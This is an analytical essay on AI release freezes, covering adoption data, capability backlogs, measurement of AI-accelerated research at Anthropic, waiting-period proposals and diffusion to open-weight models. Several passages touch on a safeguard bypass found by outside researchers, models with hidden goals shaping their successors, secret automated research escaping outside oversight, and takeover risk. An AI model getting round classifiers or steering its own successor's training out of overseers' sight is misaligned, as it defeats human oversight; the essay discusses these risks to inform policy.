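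Firms seem to plan their use of AI well in advance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between mid-December and early May, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The share using it in autumn was only slightly higher, although developers had released several record-setting models in the meantime. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate.

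Other sources give much higher figures. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that these figures measure different things. Ramp tracks payments by businesses in its own transaction sample, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figures are the best guide to ordinary American firms.

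Better models may sometimes speed up adoption. In Ramp's data, adoption grew rapidly in 2025 and then stayed flat at 45 percent in November. *Business AI adoption flatlines* links the earlier growth to a large improvement in the models and suggests that the effect had worn off. The only evidence it gives is that the two happened at about the same time, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, releasing a year's progress at once could start another surge in adoption, though the 2025 surge still took months.

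A firm that has adopted AI may use it for very little. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found, using a special set of Census questions, that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. In Goldman Sachs' survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Individuals also take time to find uses for AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of task they use it for.

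### Harms that follow access and harms that follow use

A small group of skilled criminals can begin misusing a new model almost as soon as they get access, because they don't need to train a workforce or reorganise a business first. They also need few chips, so a usage limit that stops a large company from moving its customer service to the model might hardly slow them down.

Skilled outsiders test new models quickly. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and the government knew of it within three days of the model's release. The researchers were looking for faults, not attacking anyone, and Anthropic says their method gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos-class models dangerous. The case is therefore evidence of how fast outsiders can find a bypass, but not of how much harm a serious one would do.

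A mistake in a model's safeguards can do more harm after a long freeze than after a short one because a larger backlog of unreleased abilities has built up. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon method would score low on added ability because other public models could do the same things. If the model had been a year ahead of them, an equally simple bypass could have given attackers new abilities.

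Defenders usually need longer than attackers. After someone finds a software flaw, a programmer has to write a fix and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it yet.

Job losses should come more slowly, because they seem to depend on how deeply firms use AI. In Bonney and colleagues' data, only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. Employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into their business functions or invested in it for their operations. After accounting for this, the researchers found no such link with employees' use of AI for individual tasks. AI may not have caused the declines, but the correlation fits the idea that firms have to reorganise work before they can cut many jobs.

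Other surveys have found similar results. In Goldman Sachs' survey, 6 percent of the businesses using AI had reduced their workforce and 5 percent had added jobs. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm between 2023 and 2025, even though models improved enormously in that time. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7 percent over the following three years. They could be wrong, particularly if agents make it easier to automate whole jobs, but mass layoffs in the week after a freeze ends look unlikely.

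Institutions whose problems come from individual users would feel the effects sooner. Students can do their homework with a new model even if their school hasn't adopted it. If most of them already use a chatbot, a new default model could make an assignment useless overnight as a test of what they know.

### A year's progress in one day or four steps

Suppose there is no backlog at the start, and the best public model can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The best internal models improve by 14 ECI points a year, and their time horizon doubles every four months. In one case, developers release their best models every three months. In the other, they all stop releasing for a year and then release everything on the last day.

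| | Four quarterly releases | One release after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | 3.5 points | 14 points |
| Time between steps | 3 months | 12 months |
| Public time horizon after each release | 13, 23, 38 and 64 hours | 64 hours |
| Total gain after a year | 14 points | 14 points |
| Average gain available during the year | 5.25 points | None |

The public has the same model at the end of the year whether releases are quarterly or frozen until then. Quarterly releases give people the benefits and risks of the intermediate models up to nine months earlier. People avoid those risks for a time under a freeze, but then face a step four times as large.

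Whether the large step does more harm depends on how defenders catch up. Suppose their defences can cope with the old public model, and that after each release they can close the gap by 2 points a month. They then need less than two months to deal with each quarterly release, but seven months to deal with the single one. To compare the total exposure, we can multiply the average gap by the number of months it lasts. If the step is s points and defenders close c points a month, the exposure from one release is

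s / 2 × s / c = s² / 2c

Each quarterly release gives about 3.1 point-months of exposure, or 12.25 for all four. The single release gives 49, four times the quarterly total, even though the models improve by the same amount overall.

The result changes if defenders work faster when the danger is greater. Suppose they close half of the remaining gap every month. Total exposure is about 20 point-months in both cases, because the larger gap also shrinks faster. The gap still peaks at 14 points after the single release, compared with about 4 under quarterly releases. The single release does more harm if defenders have a fixed capacity, or if a gap of 14 points is more than four times as dangerous as one of 3.5.

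Repairing software is probably closer to the first case, since only so many people can do it well. AI tools could change this by writing repairs, but someone still has to check and install them.

Quarterly releases also let developers learn from each model before releasing the next. If criminals find a way to use the first model for fraud, developers have three months to improve the safeguards on the second. After a year-long freeze, developers discover that method only when the much stronger model is already public.

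Businesses may not care much whether improvements arrive in one large step or several small ones. A firm that changes models once a year takes one large step whether or not there was a freeze, and testing one new model costs it less than testing four.

### Repairs made before release

The example assumes that nobody prepares during the freeze. But AI developers can use an unreleased model to find weaknesses it could exploit, so that people can fix them before its release. For example, once Firefox's developers have fixed the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found and users have installed the update, someone who gets the model later can't use those flaws to attack those users.

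Developers can also use the time to improve the model's safeguards. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It has since promised to give US government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.

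If defenders prepare during a freeze, the jump in access when it ends doesn't have to cause an equal jump in harm. In the worked example, if they close half of the 14-point gap before the freeze ends, seven points remain on the first day. Closing those at 2 points a month reduces the total exposure from 49 point-months to 12.25, the same as for four quarterly releases without preparation. If they close the whole gap beforehand, the exposure falls to zero, even though the public frontier still jumps by 14 points.

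Developers can prepare for quarterly releases too, so a freeze has an advantage over them only if it gets more software flaws fixed. Whether it does depends on its rules. If a freeze bars all outside access, the people who maintain important software can't use the new models to look for flaws, and the developer's staff have to do it for them. An exemption for defenders would help, but it would also give more people a chance to leak or misuse the model.

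Repairs work best against weaknesses that somebody can find and fix once. They are less useful against fraud, where the weakness is that people believe a convincing message. Some organisations also take years to update their software, or never do. Publishing a repair can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Testing misses some weaknesses, however long it lasts. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before it released Fable 5, but still missed the bypass that the Amazon researchers found. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked that method more than 99 percent of the time. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such methods. A longer freeze would give testers more time, but the same testers, given another six months, may not think of what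 millions of new users will try in the first week.

Employers and schools have even less information, because they can't test a model they don't have access to. They could still use the freeze to adapt to the models they already have. In Goldman Sachs' survey, about 74 percent of the business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees should use it.

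## Using unreleased models to build their successors

The jumps described so far happen when a freeze ends. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, could happen during the freeze. The developer would use its unreleased models for AI research that produces better models, which would then speed up the research further. Customers would still have the model from the first day of the freeze, so they might notice nothing.

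The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this trend "recursive self-improvement", meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. AI can't do that yet, and the institute doesn't consider it inevitable. But the feedback can start much earlier, because a model that only speeds up human researchers also makes the next model arrive sooner.

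### How the loop works

A developer doesn't need to release a model to customers before using it to build the next one. Its engineers can use the model to write and debug code for experiments, which lets them test more ideas each week. The model can also produce training material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can write a large number of maths problems and keep only the ones whose answers check out, which gives the next model reliable examples. The model can also build the game-like environments in which its successor practises during reinforcement learning. The developer then trains the successor with the better methods and data, and gives it to the same engineers.

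New internal models can follow each other quickly. Of the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied, the one codenamed Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Whether the loop gathers speed depends on two numbers. Each new model makes research s times as fast. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes d times as much work as the one before. If the number of chips stays the same, the time needed for each model, compared with the last one, is

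T(n+1) / T(n) = d / s

The loop sustains itself if s is greater than d. Each model then takes less time to build than the one before, even though it is harder. If s is smaller than d, the models still help, but progress slows unless something else, such as more chips, makes up the difference.

The table applies this to a one-year freeze in which the first new model takes three months and every model adds 3.5 ECI points:

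| s | d | Months for each of the first four models | Models finished in a year | Points added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 3, 2.4, 1.9, 1.5 | 7 | 24.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 3, 3.8, 4.7, 5.9 | 3 | 10.5 |

In the first row, the times shrink so quickly that the formula gives an infinite number of models within 15 months. That can't happen, because however good the ideas are, a training run on a given set of chips and the experiments before it take time. Transformer's article points to data as another limit, because outside mathematics and programming, AI will probably need new methods that let it learn more from each example.

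A company can also get much faster without meeting the condition. In the last row, suppose that a new tool doubles research speed once. The next model takes six weeks instead of three months, but each one after that still takes a quarter longer than the last, and by the fifth model the company is slower than it was before the doubling. A measured speedup is therefore not enough to show that the loop can sustain itself.

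### Why secrecy might make it worse

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo expected a company that built AGI to use it for AI research before the public knew it existed. Only a small group would then be able to notice that the system had goals of its own. The company's leaders would also have enormous power, and hardly anyone outside could hold them to account.

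*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the evaluation group Apollo Research published the same year, describes similar risks. Automated research could cause a rapid rise in capability inside one company without outsiders detecting it. A model with hidden goals would be especially dangerous if used for this research, because it could influence how the company trains the next model.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* shows what the gap might look like. A fictional company called OpenBrain finishes Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps it for its own research. It has Agent-3 by March but releases only a smaller, cheaper version, in July. By September, Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain holds its models back because they are more useful to it as researchers than as products, and not because anyone has imposed a release freeze.

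All three works assume that AI can speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. There was little data on this in 2025 and more by the end of 2026, nearly all of it about Anthropic.

### What Anthropic measured

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusions. Much of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

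In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests were too easy for the latest models (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the report was even less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup just below two times, and it called a figure above two "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's indicators, so "not yet twice" misled readers about how close Anthropic was.

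In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The company still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two results are more compatible than they might seem. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, the share of work that AI leads can rise very quickly while research speeds up much less.

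### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough measurement so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

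The result is sensitive to the method of analysis. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The figure might also be too high because the index is biased towards tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could also inflate the figure.

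METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that contribution. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Individual gains also don't fully carry over to the company, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for chips and for results.

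People were still doing the most important work in October. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the main stages of training. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this finding.

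In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

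Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions two sceptics at rival companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The objections were that Anthropic had removed so much from the public report that it lacked rigour, and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't fully answer the second objection, because a company also needs chips for experiments.

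### Whether the loop can sustain itself

None of these figures shows whether s is greater than d. Most researchers who have tried to estimate this think it isn't. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On one reading, this means that if each model takes 20 percent more work than the last, it speeds up research by only 2 to 4 percent. The economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors also estimated in 2026 that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI has progressed faster but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

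Noahpinion also gives a counterargument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. Patel thinks AI research is similar to the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, with many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to pursue them. If he is right, s could rise suddenly, and estimates from past data would not predict the rise.

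Naam wrote in September, when he could argue that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's findings weaken that part of his case, at least for Anthropic, where the evidence now supports a real acceleration. His argument about diminishing returns still stands, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a doubling. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

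In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. thezvi himself puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. A one-year release freeze beginning in December 2026 would cover most of that period but do nothing to prevent AI research from being automated.

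### What a freeze adds to the loop

Developers use their new models for research with or without a freeze, as Anthropic did with Models 2 to 4. A freeze mainly changes how long outsiders go without seeing the results.

In the fastest case in the table above, staff have seven new models after a year. If the developer released each one three months after finishing it, customers would have four of them, leaving them three behind. Under a freeze, they would be seven behind. In the steady case, customers would be one model behind without a freeze and four behind with it. A strong loop therefore creates a large gap even without a freeze, and a freeze makes it larger.

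Customers who received those four models would also see the wait for each new one get shorter. A freeze removes that warning. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Infobae reports that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times before METR added the unreleased models.

Outsiders can also find out when staff talk to reporters, as they did to Axios in November, when companies publish proofs, or when evaluators work inside the companies. But the METR study shows the limits of inside access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies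 go faster too. That is a serious reason for redacting, and it would apply just as much during a freeze.

Rules that take effect at release would also stop working. If a law requires a risk assessment only before a model goes on sale, a developer that sells nothing new never has to write one. Amodei's November proposals would close this gap. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants mandatory assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally.

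A freeze probably does little to speed up the loop itself. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that any chips freed for research no longer bring in revenue, which pays for new chips.

### A waiting period between models

A release freeze doesn't stop developers from using unreleased models to build their successors, so slowing that loop requires a different rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named AI's growing ability to build the next generation as the main cause of faster progress since the summer. In his second essay, he proposed a speed limit that would require developers to wait after finishing a model before using it to improve future ones.

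Anthropic is testing this rule with a 14-day wait, which Lotz calls experimental, for models that advance the frontier. Safety research is exempt, so safety staff can use a new model before capabilities researchers can. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

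Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff can go on using the previous model. What the developer loses is the extra speed. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by

w · (1 − 1/s)

days, as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. The delays are short when the new model is only a little more helpful than the old one:

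| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows developers only a little if the sceptics are right about the loop and most if the loop is strong, which is an advantage over a fixed pause. In the fastest case from the earlier table, a 14-day wait after every model would reduce the number finished in a year from seven to six. A wait of 60 or 90 days would reduce it to four, the number the developer would finish if the loop gave no acceleration. Other values of s and d would give different results, but two weeks seems too short for much more than a first look at the model.

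The rule also has loopholes. A developer might make many small updates and claim that none advances the frontier. The safety exemption could be another loophole, because safety work often improves capabilities too. For example, a researcher who uses the new model to find out why a training run produced bad behaviour may learn how to make the next run more effective.

### Objections to the waiting period

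Some politicians think Amodei's plans are much too weak. After his September essay, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). After Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he has with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A wait slows the loop without stopping it, so it can't satisfy anyone who thinks the end result is unacceptable.

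Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's framework but doubts that it can be enforced. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around. He also thinks the evaluators inside the companies have had less access than employees, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Both doubts apply to a waiting period, because enforcing one would require somebody to know what hundreds of researchers were using a model for, every day for up to three months, and to distinguish safety work from everything else.

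Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can, or how the company would find out if it were wrong. Extra weeks with a new model help only if staff know what to look for and would act on what they found.

In an objection to the plan quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects such rules to favour large companies that can afford lawyers. The power to extend the wait makes the worry about officials more pressing, since an agency could keep extending it until the delay became a ban.

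Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but considers this a fairly narrow risk. The essay distinguishes it from "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input into making more of itself, as iron tools are in making iron. Developers have long used AI to improve AI, and the author worries that fear of a runaway loop will lead governments to restrict all such use. A 90-day wait would restrict some of it, because the wait would apply to a model that merely helps engineers write code as well as to one that could run the research alone.

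In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should prepare to slow automated AI research without yet deciding to do so. They take the danger seriously partly because more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed a letter asking for the tools to control the pace of this research. But they also note that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medicines, so they prefer measures that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be overblown.

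## How a freeze ends: in stages, all at once, or because others catch up

A waiting period between models would slow the growth of a backlog, but the size of the jump also depends on how the freeze ends. A developer or a government can plan to release the stored capability in stages, though a rival or a thief can end the freeze before anyone is ready.

### Defenders first

A developer can start by giving the withheld model only to people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare suppliers,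 according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

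Most of this work was still unfinished in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check each one first. These counts leave out what the partners fixed in their own software. Many of the findings may also not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, compared with only 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

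Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* also criticises the lack of repairs and published details, and says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's figures are evidence against this, although they compare Mythos Preview with only one older model.

Early access for defenders reduces the jump in harm but not the jump in the capabilities available to the public. It also needs more time than Glasswing had. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that its maintainers can fix it. That period ended on July 6 for a flaw discovered on the day Glasswing began, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The public release therefore relied heavily on Fable 5's classifiers.

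Adding partners raises the risk of a leak, but a small programme leaves most defenders out. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but by June it had invited about 200 organisations.

### One model with different safeguards

A developer can instead release the model to everyone but block its answers in dangerous fields, then lift the blocks for users it has checked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, offered in this way. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced hacking requests. It planned to widen access and relax the model's cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards.

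A developer can release a model with classifiers that restrict its use for hacking, so that customers get the improvement in hacking later than the other improvements. The developer can then make that improvement available gradually by relaxing the classifiers a little at a time, without retraining the model.

The classifiers also block some harmless work, as Fable 5's users found. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so Anthropic calls it a major challenge to build safeguards that are both strong and precise. A serious bypass would end the staged release at once for everyone who learned it. The method also works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the classifiers.

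### Releasing the backlog in steps

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum interval between one company's frontier releases. The interval might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone could check compliance from the release dates, although somebody would have to decide which models count. The post argues that Chinese companies might agree because a few weeks' delay matters little to a company already months behind.

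The ceiling matters because, at the normal rate of progress, developers store 3.2 to 3.5 ECI points in 12 weeks and 6.5 to 6.9 in 24. A 24-week interval would make every release a bigger step than the largest on Epoch's list.

Developers could also use intervals to unwind a freeze. Suppose they end a one-year freeze with four stored models, each 3.5 points better than the last, and defenders can close 2 points of the gap a month. The table compares three ways to release the models, leaving out any that developers finish after the freeze:

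| Release plan | Largest gap defenders face | Total exposure, in point-months | Wait for the best stored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14 points | 49 | None |
| One model a month | 8 points | 28 | 3 months |
| One model every seven and a half weeks | 3.5 points | 12 | About 5 months |

The slowest plan cuts the exposure to a quarter, because defenders can deal with each model before the next one arrives. But customers wait five more months for the best stored model, and by then the developers have built up about 6 new points of backlog.

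A developer acting alone probably wouldn't release an intermediate model once it had a better one. It would have to test the old model and find chips to run it, and meanwhile it would lose customers to a competitor that released its best model straight away. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and waited for its successor, although Astra's faults were also a reason.

Price can change this, as the success of the cheaper Opus 5 suggests. A developer might be happy to release small, cheap models distilled from its best one, and these would serve as intermediate steps. A large old model that costs as much to run as the newest would probably stay unreleased unless a rule applied to every developer.

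Companies that agree to delay products may look like a cartel. The LessWrong post suggests that they publicly commit the extra time to safety testing and outside review, which would make the purpose of the delay clearer. Competition authorities may still object, so a government rule would be legally safer for the companies than a private agreement.

### Release tied to a safety test

A freeze can also end model by model, as each one passes a test. Anthropic's November pause works roughly like this, since releases resume when its misuse classifiers are good enough.

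In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that is broader than a release freeze because it also stops training. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers are told and do the same. They all resume only after analysing the danger, adding precautions and meeting a safety threshold. The same kind of threshold could govern releases alone.

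A freeze that ends when the developer passes a test gives it a reason to improve its safeguards, whereas under a fixed end date it only has to wait. Johnson reports that Amodei makes a similar argument about training: he prefers pauses that last until safeguards are ready over limits on computing power, because such pauses reward companies for building safer technology. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposals would also let regulators block a commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

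Ending a freeze only when models pass safety tests reduces the sudden rise in harm more reliably than the sudden rise in access. If one better classifier makes every withheld model safe enough, the developer can release a year's progress in a day. Customers and investors also have no release date to plan for.

The hardest part is choosing the pass mark. Alaga and Schuett want it to stop models only rarely, because a pause is so disruptive, but also to catch every dangerous one. They leave open how to balance these aims. If a company sets its own pass mark, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved or the standard fell. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, but a standard set in advance by someone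 else would have made this easier to judge.

### How a capability spreads to other developers

All of these plans assume that the developer still controls the capability it is holding back. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why that control is temporary. They write the performance p that a developer gets for spending i on training as

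p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. As better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Any given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. A new ability therefore appears first at a company with a very large budget. Smaller companies, and eventually individuals, can afford it later, but by then the leader has something better.

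The speed of this process follows from two trends they report. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. That is close to what happened to the price of training such an image classifier, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the leader spent C on a model and a follower has a budget of b, the follower can afford to match it after

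6.5 months × log2(C/b)

A follower with half the leader's budget is six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth is almost 22 months behind.

Language models now spread faster than this suggests. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, models from smaller companies scored far below GPT-4 on general tests. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about four months behind the frontier. By the formula, a developer four months behind would need about two thirds of the leader's budget. If open-weight developers spend much less than that, either costs are falling faster than they did for image classifiers or the developers have shortcuts.

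Developers who are behind can catch up faster by training their models on the answers of a competitor's better one, which is called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation. A release freeze prevents outsiders from distilling the newest models, since they can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Followers might fall further behind during a freeze as a result.

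Other changes could help the leader. Pilz and colleagues observed that companies had stopped publishing their methods, and suggested that a leader might one day use its own models to speed up its research. METR's findings at Anthropic indicate that this has begun.

Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz, and puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur. Anthropic also expected others to catch up with Mythos. In a draft post that it made public by mistake, it predicted "an upcoming wave of models" that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, according to Fortune (2026). In June, it thought many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in hacking after only four months.

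Pilz and colleagues recommend using the leader's better model to build defences before a dangerous ability spreads. Glasswing is an attempt to do this for software. Pilz and colleagues expect the approach to work less well in biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent someone designed with a weaker one.

### A one-year freeze with open models four months behind

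Suppose the leading developer has no backlog and stops releasing models for a year. Its internal models keep improving by 14 ECI points a year, and open-weight models match each of them four months later. To keep the example simple, no other developer is closer. The table gives scores relative to the developer's last released model:

| Month of the freeze | Best internal model | Best open-weight model | Lead that only the developer has |
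|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 14 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

The developer's lead over the best public model stops growing after four months, when open models match the developer's last release. By the end of the year, the developer's unreleased model is 14 points better than that release, but anyone can download an open model that is 9.3 points better. Lifting the freeze therefore raises the public frontier by only 4.7 points.

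Any single ability stays exclusive to the developer for at most four months, however long the freeze lasts. If the developer's model becomes dangerously good at hacking in month 2, an open model will be equally good by month 6. If the developer needs until month 10 to build safeguards, the freeze won't have given it enough time, because criminals will use the open model, which they can run without classifiers.

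From month 6, withholding the original model does little to protect the public from that level of hacking ability. It may even do harm, because defenders can't use the version with safeguards or the better models that followed it. The developer would still have a reason to hold back newer abilities that open models lack.

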